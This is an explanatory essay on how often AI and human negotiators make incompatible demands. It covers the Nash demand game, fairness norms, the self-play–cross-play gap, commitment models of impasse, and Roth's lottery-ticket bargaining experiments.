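# Measuring the risk of incompatible demands between firm AI negotiators

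## What incompatible demands are and how they are counted

Two negotiators make incompatible demands when the shares they ask for add up to more than there is to divide. If neither gives way, they miss a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. Economists have studied this problem since the mid-twentieth century, with labour disputes and international conflict in mind, and it now arises for AI systems too. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy those systems without coordinating. The two systems may then have different ideas of a fair share.

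In the simplest version, two agents divide 100 tokens. Each demands a number of tokens at the same time, without communicating. If both ask for 50, the demands are compatible and each gets 50. If both ask for 60, the demands total 120, more than the 100 available, and both get nothing. If both ask for 40, each gets 40 and the remaining 20 tokens go to nobody.

In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a fixed amount, the pie. If the shares add up to no more than the pie, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise each gets the disagreement payoff, which is what they have without a deal (here, zero). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models on this form of the game, with a pie of 100 tokens and zero for both sides when the demands exceed 100.

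### Why the rules leave the outcome open

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. One example is 70 against 30. If the first player asks for 71, the demands add up to more than 100 and it gets nothing; if it asks for 69, it gets one token less. The same holds for the second player at 30. The same reasoning applies to 50 against 50, 99 against 1, and every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. The pair 100 against 100 is also an equilibrium, because every demand earns zero against an opponent that asks for everything.

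There are also equilibria in which the players randomise, and in these their demands sometimes clash. Suppose each agent asks for 40 two times in three and for 60 otherwise. A demand of 40 is always compatible with the other agent's, so it earns 40. A demand of 60 is compatible only with a demand of 40, so it earns 60 two times in three, or 40 on average. No other demand does better, so neither agent has a reason to change. Yet both ask for 60 in one encounter out of nine, so the incompatibility rate, the share of encounters in which the two sides' demands are incompatible, is 11%. The same construction with demands of 10 and 90 gives a rate of 79%. So we can't tell from equilibrium analysis alone whether two agents who respond perfectly to each other will clash rarely or most of the time.

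The mathematician John Nash saw the difficulty. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed two routes to a bargaining solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a game. The demand game is part of that model. In the version that *Econometrica* printed in 1953, Nash selected one equilibrium by making the limit on the total of the demands uncertain. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) explain in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that demands adding up to slightly more than 100 then have some chance of being compatible, and that this chance falls quickly as the total rises. A player's expected payoff is its demand multiplied by that chance.

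When one player demands 70 tokens and the other demands 30, one more token increases the smaller demand by a thirtieth and the larger by only a seventieth, but the extra risk is the same for both. The player at 30 therefore has more reason to raise their demand, while the player at 70 has more reason to hold back. These incentives balance only when the demands are equal. As the blur shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches 50 against 50 or, if the two sides value the pie differently, the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

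In their early textbook on game theory, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but added that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, found a more specific weakness by letting the chance of fitting fall at different speeds for the two players. For example, one player's chance may have dropped to 93% when the other's has dropped to 84%. With that ratio of speeds, the same limiting argument selects a 70–30 split. For any split that leaves both players something, there is a ratio that makes it the stable one. The journal version of *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* presents this as a disproof of Nash's claim that only one equilibrium is stable.

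How much this weakens Nash's argument depends on the source of the uncertainty. Equal speeds are a natural assumption if both players are unsure about the size of the pie in the same way, but if each is unsure about the other, there is no reason for their doubts to match.

### Focal points and fairness norms

People often do settle such games without talking. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are outcomes that stand out so that each player expects the other to choose them. In his example, two army commanders who want to halt without a battle may both stop at a river. The commander who ends up with less territory accepts the river as the line because there is no other line that both would think of. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, separate cues in the payoffs, such as an equal split, from cues in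 labels, such as the name of an option or Schelling's river. They also warn against reading too much into equal splits, since people may choose 50–50 because they like equality, whatever they expect of the other side.

A fairness norm is a rule for choosing among deals that benefit both sides. Stastny and colleagues write such norms as formulas that score each deal. One formula adds the two payoffs, another counts only the worse-off side's payoff, and a third multiplies the two sides' gains, as in Nash's solution. They expect a reasonable formula to be impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the two players swap places. Impartial formulas agree on equal treatment when the game is the same for both players, but they can favor different deals when the players' positions differ.

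Let a token be worth 3 cents to agent A and 1 cent to agent B. Equal tokens means 50 each, which gives A 150 cents and B 50 cents. Equal money means 25 tokens for A and 75 for B, which gives each of them 75 cents. Both norms are impartial and both are a kind of equality. Equal tokens even has Nash's solution behind it, since tripling one side's payoff does not move the point at which the product is largest. Each agent now asks for the share that its own norm assigns to it:

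| | B asks for 50 (equal tokens) | B asks for 75 (equal money) |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 50 (equal tokens)** | 100 in all: the demands fit | 125 in all: both get nothing |
| **A asks for 25 (equal money)** | 75 in all: 25 tokens go to nobody | 100 in all: the demands fit |

A deal can fail simply because each agent follows a defensible norm that happens to favour it, even if neither agent is greedy or badly built. A game with tokens of equal value is therefore an easy test, because the obvious focal point and the usual norms all allow a 50–50 split. A low incompatibility rate in that game is weak evidence about cases in which the two sides differ.

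### Why copies can look safe

Suppose one developer trains an agent on equal tokens, another trains one on equal money, and each tests its agent against a copy. In both tests, the demands fit every time and the pair takes all 100 tokens. When the two agents then meet each other, they get nothing if the equal-tokens agent sits in seat A and 75 tokens between them if it sits in seat B.

In self-play, an agent meets a copy of itself or its training partner. In cross-play, it meets an agent from a separate training run or another developer. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two agents as the average over both ways of seating them. In the token example, the two seatings score 0 and 75, so the cross-play score is 37.5 tokens, against 100 in self-play. The difference of 62.5 is the self-play–cross-play gap. Wolski, Hoernle and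 colleagues write that a large gap "reveals over-reliance on arbitrary conventions formed during training", but the gap in the token example is large even though the conventions are principled.

The gap first drew attention in games where all players share one score. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that agents from one training method, SAD, coordinated with their own partners but failed with every other SAD agent. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found a similar pattern in a kitchen game. Agents scored high with their training partners in most layouts, but many pairings of agents from different training runs did poorly or failed completely. In two layouts, the gap almost vanished. These agents had no conflict of interest, but players in a demand game do, in addition to their clashing habits.

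Testing an agent with one from a second training run is a convenient substitute for testing it with an unfamiliar agent. To check how good a substitute it is, Wolski and colleagues compared 11 versions of one training algorithm that differed in technical details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with separately trained agents of the same version and 4.85 with agents of other versions, which is not a meaningful difference. This is reassuring for developers who have agreed on an algorithm. But the two developers in the token example have no such agreement, and neither would find the problem by repeatedly retraining its own agent.

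Copies of a language model also do well together because a model that knows it faces a copy can predict the copy's choice by considering what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), thirteen models played games without communication, and each knew only that its counterparts were running the same model. Two of them consistently beat the equilibrium benchmark in two-player games. This way of predicting is much less useful against a different model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with their copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other. When they played against a model with 8 billion parameters that did not cooperate, every pairing ended in mutual defection.

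Self-play can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that always asks for 60 clashes with every copy of itself but is compatible with one that asks for 40. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects among 15 language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. Overall, pairs reached the best joint outcome 63% of the time in self-play and 57% in cross-play. In Battle of the Sexes, however, where two sides want to match but prefer different options, the rate was 6 percentage points higher in cross-play, because two copies tend to each insist on their own favourite. To find the incompatibility rate between different agents, an evaluator has to pair different agents or calculate the rate from what each does separately.

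### Rates and losses

Cobben and colleagues reconstructed games by combining two models' answers afterwards. They could do this for any pair without running a new game because their questions to each model contained nothing about its opponent. The same method works for the demand game, where it requires each agent's solo demand distribution, which is how often the agent makes each possible demand without reference to any particular opponent. Multiplying the two probabilities for every pair of demands that adds up to more than 100, then summing the results, gives the incompatibility rate. The method fails if the agents know something about each other and adjust their demands to it.

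The impasse rate is the share of encounters that end without a deal. In the one-shot game nobody can reconsider, so every clash is an impasse and the two rates coincide. In most real negotiations somebody still can, and then firmness matters: the probability that an agent keeps its demand after learning that it does not fit the other side's. (An agent can also make itself firm beforehand by a commitment, a step that makes it costly or impossible to lower the demand later.) If the agents decide independently, and one concession is enough for a deal, then

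impasse rate = incompatibility rate × firmness of A × firmness of B.

If demands clash in 40% of encounters, the impasse rate is 10% when both sides have a firmness of 0.5 and 32% when both have a firmness of 0.9. The formula applies only when some available deal is better for both sides than no deal. Otherwise, walking away is the right result and should not be counted as a failure.

Value lost is the part of the possible gain that nobody receives, and neither rate measures it. In the earlier example, where agents ask for 40 two times in three and for 60 otherwise, the two agents together collect 80 tokens on average and lose 20. About 11 of the lost tokens come from clashes and about 9 from encounters in which both asked for 40, so the impasse rate misses nearly half the loss. The value lost in a clash also depends on the disagreement payoff. If each side can get 20 tokens elsewhere, a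 clash destroys 60. If failure leaves each side 100 tokens worse off, as a war might, the same clash destroys 300.

The central question is how the incompatibility rate and the impasse rate grow with each side's firmness and with its uncertainty about the other. The formula above is not enough to work this out, because it takes the incompatibility rate as given, while agents choose their demands based on how they expect the other side to react. In the example with unequal token values, A does better asking for 50 than for 25 if it thinks B is more likely than not to ask for 50. B does better asking for 75 than for 50 if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that A will ask for 25. Both can hold these beliefs at once, in which case their demands are incompatible even though each has reasoned correctly from its beliefs.

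Now suppose A never backs down, but knows that B will open with 75 and may back down to 50. If B's firmness is below one half, A should ask for 50. Every encounter then begins with a clash, and fewer than half end in an impasse. If B's firmness is above one half, A should ask for 25, and there are no clashes. But if A misjudges B's firmness as 0.4 when it is really 0.9, A asks for 50, and nine encounters in ten end with nothing for either side.

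## Simultaneous commitments: the Crawford and Ellingsen–Miettinen models

Firmness can make the other side ask for less, so both sides have a reason to become firm before the negotiation starts. If both succeed, there is no deal. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described this problem before anyone had formally modeled it.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer just announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Using an agent can also make the limit credible. If a board of directors authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months,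 the agent has no power to offer more. A negotiating program is in much the same position if nobody can change its instructions in time.

The tactic works for whoever uses it first, provided the other side finds out. Schelling then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its sender from the moment of signing. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then "both are bound to incompatible positions". (AI systems may be able to make commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to, which letters cannot do.)

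### Crawford's two stages

Crawford (1982) turned this into a model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two sides decide at the same moment whether to commit themselves, and to what share. If their demands clash, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then chooses, again at the same moment, whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

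Real negotiators go back and forth, but Crawford (2013), in the later lectures *Behavioural Economics*, gives a reason why simultaneous demands can still stand in for a long negotiation. If the sides lose little by waiting before a deadline, all that matters about each side's strategy is the lowest share it can be brought to accept by then, so the two minimums work like two demands.

Crawford could not solve the model when the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, so most of the analysis uses a simpler case, in which there is either no penalty or one so large that nobody would back down. Let q be the chance that the penalty is that large. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) keeps this set-up except for what happens when both sides back down. Crawford fixes the compromise in advance, whereas Dutta gives each side what the other offered plus half of what is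 left over.

In one equilibrium of Dutta's version, with q = 0.3 and a pie of 100 tokens, both sides ask for 65. There is a 9% chance that both are stuck and get nothing. There is a 42% chance that exactly one is stuck, in which case that side gets 65 and the other gets 35. In the remaining 49% of cases neither is stuck, so both back down and each gets 50. Each side averages 45.5 tokens. A side that asked for 35 from the start would get only 35.

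A demand of 65 is the most both sides can make while a free side is still willing to back down. If a free side backs down, it gets 35 or 50, depending on whether the other side is stuck, which is worth 45.5 on average. If it sticks, it gets 65 only when the other side is also free, which has a 70% chance, so sticking is also worth 45.5 on average. In general, this demand is (1 + q)/2 of the pie, as Dutta works out in an earlier draft, and the impasse rate is q².

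Both sides would be better off if they both asked for 50, but with q = 0.3 each has an incentive to demand more. If one side raises its demand to 65 while the other stays at 50, it loses its 50 tokens when both are stuck, but gains 15 when only the other side can back down and 7.5 when both can. Its average rises from 50 to 52.3. Dutta proves that the same incentive exists at every compatible pair of demands if q is below one half, so every equilibrium then carries some risk of impasse.

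With q = 0.9, any demand above 50 against an opponent demanding 50 ends in impasse at least 81% of the time, so it earns at most 19 tokens on average. Equal demands of 50 are therefore an equilibrium, but so are demands of 95 on both sides, which end in impasse 81% of the time. In this model, weak commitments make some impasse unavoidable, while strong ones can lead to either compatible demands or a high risk of impasse, depending on what the two sides expect of each other.

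### A small price for committing

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, add a small cost of making a commitment. They also rely less on the two sides' expectations. Most of their results come from iterated strict dominance, which removes every choice that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats the process with the remaining choices.

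Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument for the case where commitments never fail. Suppose a commitment costs 1 token and two flexible sides split the pie 50–50. Neither side has a reason to commit to 50 or less, because it would get at least as much by staying flexible, without paying the token. Any side that commits therefore demands more than 50, so if both commit, their demands are incompatible.

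Now consider committing to 70. Against a flexible opponent it earns 69, and against a committed one it loses the token. Compare a side that commits to the whole pie with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays flexible. Against a flexible opponent it averages 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 50, or 84.3. Against a committed one it loses at most 0.7 of a token. The mixture is better in both cases, and the same reasoning rules out every commitment between 50 and 100. Only two choices survive (A's payoff comes first):

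| | B stays flexible | B commits to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 0, 99 |
| **A commits to 100** | 99, 0 | −1, −1 |

This leaves the three outcomes that Ellingsen and Miettinen report. In two of them, one side commits, the other stays flexible, and the committed side takes everything. In the third, each side randomises between committing and staying flexible. A side will do this only if both options give it the same average return, which requires the other side to commit 98% of the time. Both sides then commit in 96% of encounters, and each gets an average of 1 token out of a possible 50.

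A lower commitment cost makes impasse more likely. At 5 tokens, each side commits 90% of the time and the impasse rate is 81%; as the cost approaches zero, the impasse rate approaches 100%. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2007 working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, concludes that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has the authority and gets all the surplus.

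### When attempts can fail

When commitments can fail, the impasse rate is lower, but the two outcomes in which one side gives way disappear. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that if each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides attempt to commit to the whole pie, with an impasse rate of q².

An example with q = 0.5 shows why. Suppose B attempts to commit. If A stays flexible, it gets 50 when B's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, for an average of 25. If A also attempts, it gets nothing when B's commitment holds (probability 1/2), 100 when only its own holds (1/4), and 50 when neither holds (1/4). That averages 37.5, or 36.5 after the cost of 1 token. If B stays flexible instead, A gets 74 on average by attempting and 50 by staying flexible. Attempting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends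 up with 36.5 on average, when both could have had 50 by staying flexible, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Chance that an attempt holds (q) | Impasse rate (q²) | Average if both attempt | Average for a side that alone stays flexible | Highest cost at which both still attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 45.5 | 35 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

(Averages are in tokens, before the cost of the attempt.)

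Here, the incompatibility rate in the earlier formula for the impasse rate is 100% and q is the firmness of each side, so all the variation in the impasse rate comes from firmness. The result is difficult to use for real agents because someone would have to estimate q from their behaviour.

The last column follows from a short calculation. Against an opponent that attempts to commit, one's own attempt matters only if it holds and the opponent's fails, which happens with probability q(1 − q). It then brings 100 tokens instead of the 50 from staying flexible. The expected gain is therefore 50q(1 − q) tokens, and "below 1" means far enough below 1 for this gain to exceed the cost of attempting. At q = 0.99, for example, the gain is only about half a token, so a cost of 1 token is already too much, and the game has the same three outcomes as it does without failures.

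### When the two sides differ

If A's attempt to commit holds with probability q₁ and B's with probability q₂, independently, the impasse rate is q₁ × q₂ as long as both sides still want to attempt. The gain from attempting is now 50q₁(1 − q₂) for A and 50q₂(1 − q₁) for B.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.3, attempting commitment gains A 31.5 tokens and B only 1.5. If an attempt costs 1 token, both sides make it, and the impasse rate is 27%, the product of q₁ and q₂. A then collects 66.5 tokens on average and B 6.5, before costs. If an attempt costs 2 tokens, B does not make one, so the impasse rate is zero. The product is thus an upper limit on the impasse rate when attempts are independent. It is least reliable as an estimate when one side is nearly certain to be firm and the other knows it, because the other side then has little to gain from attempting commitment.

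It also matters whether the two sides' commitments fail independently. Suppose the same event frees both sides or neither, as might happen with two copies of one system that share a loophole. A side can then never be stuck while its opponent is free, so it gains nothing by attempting to commit when its opponent also attempts. The game again has two outcomes in which one side gives way and one in which both randomise. With q = 0.5 and a cost of 1 token, the randomised outcome has an impasse rate of 46%, compared with 25% for independent attempts.

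### Uncertainty about the other side's demand

In the Ellingsen–Miettinen outcome, each side knows exactly what the other will ask for. In his lectures, by contrast, Crawford treats each side's uncertainty about which of the many equilibria the other has in mind as central to bargaining.

The effect of such uncertainty can be worked out for one agent in the one-shot demand game. Take the pie as 1, and suppose the other side's demand is equally likely to be anywhere within w of one half. The agent asks for x. The demands fit if the other side asks for no more than 1 − x. For any x between 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w, this has probability

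(1/2 + w − x) / 2w.

The agent's expected payoff is x times this probability, which is largest at x = 1/4 + w/2. But the agent can also ask for 1/2 − w, which always fits. If w is below 1/6, the safe demand is the larger of the two and also the better one, so there is no clash. Above 1/6, it pays to take a risk, and the chance of a clash is

3/4 − 1/(8w).

In tokens:

| Uncertainty (w) | Best demand | Clash risk | Tokens that nobody gets, on average |
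|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0% | 10 |
| 16.7 | 33.3 | 0% | 16.7 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 25% | 39 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 62.5 |

When uncertainty is small, the agent gives up some tokens to avoid a clash, and nobody observes one. Once uncertainty passes the threshold, the agent would have to give up too many tokens to rule out a clash, so it accepts some risk, which rises quickly. The agent loses tokens even below the threshold, starting with the first token of uncertainty.

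These risks are real only if the other side's demands do vary that much, for instance because opponents come from many developers. If two agents both make this calculation with the same w, neither asks for more than 50, so their demands never conflict. Each has overestimated how unpredictable the other is, and as a result they leave tokens unclaimed.

A shared mistake about the centre of the range is more dangerous. Suppose each agent expects the other to ask for about 40. If both are sure of this to within 5 tokens, each asks for 55 and they clash every time. If both allow for an error of 15 tokens, the added doubt lowers each demand to 45 and they never clash.

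Firmness matters when the other side can still back down after a clash. In the following cases, w stays at 25 tokens and the agent never backs down. If the other side never backs down either, the agent asks for 37.5 tokens and a quarter of encounters end in impasse. If the other side has a firmness of 0.7, the agent asks for about 48 tokens, and they clash in 46% of encounters and reach an impasse in 32%. Below a firmness of two thirds, the agent does best to ask for the whole pie. At 0.6, it gets the whole pie in 40% of encounters and the other 60% end in impasse. The impasse rate falls again only when the other side is much less firm, reaching 20% at a firmness of 0.2. A somewhat less firm opponent can therefore raise the impasse rate, because the agent demands more.

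### Dutta's objection

The jump to a demand of 100 is questionable because it assumes that the other side is as likely to give way when that leaves it with nothing as when it keeps half the pie. Ellingsen and Miettinen make the same assumption by treating q as fixed, whatever the two sides demand. Dutta objects to this. A ruinous penalty for retreat could force a negotiator to stick to a demand, but it is harder to see what would force one to back down regardless of what the other side does. A negotiator who can retreat without penalty, and who expects the other to retreat, would rather stick to its demand.

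Dutta therefore makes backing down a choice, as Crawford did, and lets both sides learn both costs before choosing. If backing down is either free or ruinous, an equilibrium with impasse always exists, even if both sides are certain to face the same cost. But if the cost can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie, and each side observes the costs with a very small error, impasse never occurs when both sides face the same cost. With the same range and error but independent costs, impasse cannot occur if high costs are likely enough, meaning that the chance of exceeding any given cost is at least as great as if all costs were equally likely.

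An example in which both sides face the same cost of backing down shows why. A asks for 80 tokens and B for 60, so A is offering B 20 and B is offering A 40. If backing down costs 30, B would lose by accepting A's offer, but A would still gain 10 by accepting B's, so A backs down and B gets 60. If it costs more than 40, neither side would gain by backing down, and both get nothing. If it costs less than 20, either side would gain by accepting the other's offer, so in principle either might back down. But because of the small errors of observation, neither can be quite sure what the other will do, and in the limit the side with the riskier position, again A, backs down.

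The side with the smaller demand thus wins whenever anyone backs down, so each side wants to ask for slightly less than the other until their demands are compatible. In the free-or-ruinous case, neither side has this reason to ask for less, because a side facing a ruinous cost sticks to its demand whether it is offered 5 tokens or 45, and a side that can retreat for free against a stuck opponent will do so for any positive offer.

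The difference therefore depends on the assumption about whether a greedier demand makes the opponent less willing to back down. Continuous costs alone do not prevent an impasse, since Dutta also gives an example in which both sides face the same continuous cost, observe it without error, and still reach one.

Which version is more realistic depends on what commits the negotiator to its demand. Dutta has in mind political leaders, who lose support if they retreat. In 2011, the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither could know beforehand how the public would react, but rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down. Such losses vary in size and can be observed. Schelling's agent, by contrast, has instructions from an absent board and cannot accept anything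 above its limit. For negotiators like this, q² remains the better guide.

### Clashes that end in compromise

A later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), models negotiation over repeated rounds, with a penalty for backing down that is known from the start and larger for larger concessions. In equilibria without randomised demands, a clash never ends with one side giving way in the same round, because a side that expected to give way would have asked for less to begin with and avoided the penalty. In every round, the demands either fit exactly or clash with both sides holding firm, and after a clash the negotiation moves to another round. The sides always agree in the end, and they agree at once if they can be relied on to drop any plan that leaves both worse off.

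Yet negotiators often open with incompatible demands and then compromise. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* attributes this to commitments that rarely hold. In May 2015, for example, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of his government's "red lines". Most observers had expected this, so it is not obvious why he drew the lines.

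In Tatur's model, each side's attempt to commit holds with a small probability, and its opponent cannot see whether it has. Both sides make slightly incompatible demands and nearly always compromise somewhere between them. The demands matter because they set the limits of the compromise, and the side whose attempts are more likely to hold gets the larger share. Under Dutta's formula for the two-stage game, for example, each side asks for 52.5 tokens when q = 0.05. The incompatibility rate is then 100% but the impasse rate is 0.25%, so opening demands alone would give a very misleading picture of how often such negotiators fail to agree.

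### More parties, precedent and a laboratory test

With more than two parties, the same mechanism becomes more destructive. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study three or more players who need everyone's consent, as the European Union does for some decisions. Each can attempt to commit to a minimum share, and attempts fail independently. There is always an equilibrium in which all players make the most aggressive commitment and bet that everyone else's will fail. A deal then requires that no more than one attempt hold. If attempts hold with probability 0.3, a round of talks fails 22% of the time with three players and 47% with five, compared with 9% for two. (A failed round leads to another, so the cost is delay.)

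Miettinen and Vanberg find that requiring the consent of all players but one, instead of all players, is enough to eliminate delay, because the proposer can leave out the most demanding player. Each player then has a reason to ask for less than the others. This rule can't help two negotiators, since neither can make a deal without the other.

The two sides may bargain with each other repeatedly. In Pei's model, they divide a new pie in every period, and the last division becomes the default for the next. If the default did not depend on what the sides do, the earlier argument would still apply and nobody would commit to anything less than the whole pie. Because it does depend on what they do, there are equilibria in which both sides commit to half in almost every period, provided that they are patient and the cost of committing is small. Both must still demand the whole pie now and then.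 If a side could count on the other to ask for half, it would stay flexible to save the cost of committing, and the other would then take the whole pie and set a precedent. The game also has equilibria in which both sides fight over the whole pie, so precedent makes an even split possible but does not guarantee it.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested simultaneous commitments with 288 students in Jena, who divided 12 euros with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. In each pair, a proposer made an offer, which failed if it was below the responder's minimum. If it failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. The game had three versions. In the first, nobody could commit beforehand. In the second, only the responder could announce a binding minimum before seeing the offer. In the third, both sides committed to minimums at the same moment,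 and there was no deal if the two minimums added up to more than 12 euros.

No responder who could commit demanded 10 euros, the amount expected of a self-interested player. Most asked for 6 or close to it, and they kept closer to 6 when the proposer could commit as well. Proposers had nothing to gain from a commitment, since they could wait for the responder's minimum and then offer exactly that, but they too committed to an equal split. In the late rounds, players lost almost no money in either version with commitments. Without commitments, proposers asked for more, responders turned down low offers, and losses continued to the end.

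Binding commitments therefore helped these people to agree, the opposite of what Schelling's crossed letters would suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely reasons are reciprocity and a concern that both sides should have comparable opportunities. An equal split of 12 euros is also a strong focal point, even though the proposer's 2 euros gave a reason to divide the money 7 to 5. Every commitment in the experiment was free and certain to hold, so nobody faced the temptation that produces q², to demand everything in the hope that only the other side's commitment would fail.

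## Lottery-ticket bargaining: Roth's experiments on who knows what

Chlaß and Miettinen's students had one obvious way to divide 12 euros equally. In experiments from 1979 on, the economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues gave people two obvious ways to divide equally, like the equal tokens and equal money in the earlier example. The impasse rate depended on what the players knew about each other's stakes and about each other's knowledge.

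### The binary lottery game

Two players bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, which may be larger for one player than for the other. A player with 70 tickets therefore has a 70% chance of winning. If the players don't agree before a deadline, both get nothing.

Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why the players divide lottery tickets instead of money. In theories like Nash's, the outcome depends on how each side feels about risk, which an experimenter cannot see. The lottery removes this difficulty because each player either wins the prize or gets nothing. Cautious and reckless players alike want the highest chance of winning, so the number of tickets measures their payoff. Such theories therefore treat every game of this kind as symmetrical and predict 50 tickets each, whatever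 the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. Two divisions now stand out as equal:

| | $20 player | $5 player |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal tickets** | 50 tickets, worth $10 on average | 50 tickets, worth $2.50 on average |
| **Equal expected money** | 20 tickets, worth $4 on average | 80 tickets, worth $4 on average |

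If each side insists on the division that favours it, their demands total 130 tickets. Any deal that gives both sides some tickets is better for both than no deal, so every failure to agree is an inefficient impasse. (In other games, private information can make some no-deals unavoidable.)

The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* describe the procedure. Players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged written messages and numerical proposals while an on-screen clock counted down. A player accepted a proposal by sending back the same numbers. A monitor stopped any message that revealed the sender's identity. Players could revise their demands until the deadline, so the disagreement rates in these experiments are impasse rates.

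### Money and chips

Roth and Malouf published the first experiment in 1979 and give its details in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Eleven pairs of players knew both prizes, while in eight other pairs each player knew only their own. Everyone played four games, each against a different opponent. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so the players would have equal expected winnings if the one with the smaller prize got 75 tickets and the other got 25, a gap of 50.

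Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average, though the deals tended to cluster around the two focal points rather than around that average. The theory had predicted that neither the prizes nor the players' knowledge of them would affect the division, and both predictions failed.

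Roth first thought that ordinary game theory could still explain this, because players who know both prizes can say more to each other and so have more strategies. Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested the idea in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which players could later exchange for money. In the three conditions, players knew nothing about the other's prize, knew its size in chips, or knew both its size in chips and its value in money.

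In the middle condition, a player with fewer chips could argue for equal expected chips, just as a player with a smaller money prize could argue for equal expected money. Every message about money had a counterpart about chips, so if the extra messages were what mattered, deals should have shifted towards the player with fewer chips. They stayed close to 50–50. Only when players knew the money values did the second focal point reappear. (Isoni and colleagues summarise the middle condition differently, as a tendency to equalise expected earnings in chips, but this contradicts the experimenters' own account.)

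Crawford (1997), in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, describes the pattern as a ranking of norms that the players share. They use the most relevant kind of equality that their common information allows, with equal money first, then equal lottery tickets, then equal chips. This fits the results well, but the ranking comes from the same experiments and cannot predict where a new kind of good would belong.

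### Knowing what the other side knows

In the first experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied each player's knowledge separately. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each knew their own. There were four conditions: neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did.

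They also varied whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In the common-knowledge version, both players read the same instructions, which stated who would learn what. In the other version, they learned only that the opponent might or might not know their prize. Players could tell each other their prizes, but nothing forced them to tell the truth. The *Nash Bargaining* slides list the share of games that ended in disagreement:

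| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The terms of the deals depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When that player knew only their own prize, deals clustered around 50–50. When they knew both, a second cluster appeared around 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Crawford reports that many of the $5 players they faced wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, though most of these $5 players still settled for 50–50.

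Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and did not know whether the opponent did too. The $5 player says their prize is only $5 and asks for more than half the tickets. The $20 player cannot check this claim and doubts it. In Roth's explanation, the $5 player cannot tell whether the doubt is honest or a bargaining ploy. If it is a ploy, holding out makes sense, because the opponent already knows the claim is true and may give in before the deadline. If the doubt is honest, holding out may only confirm the opponent's impression that the $5 player is bluffing.

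With common knowledge, 19% of games ended in disagreement. The prizes and who knew them were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the difference of 14 percentage points. The $5 player's doubts may not fully explain it either, because without common knowledge the $20 player also didn't know whether the opponent had seen both prizes.

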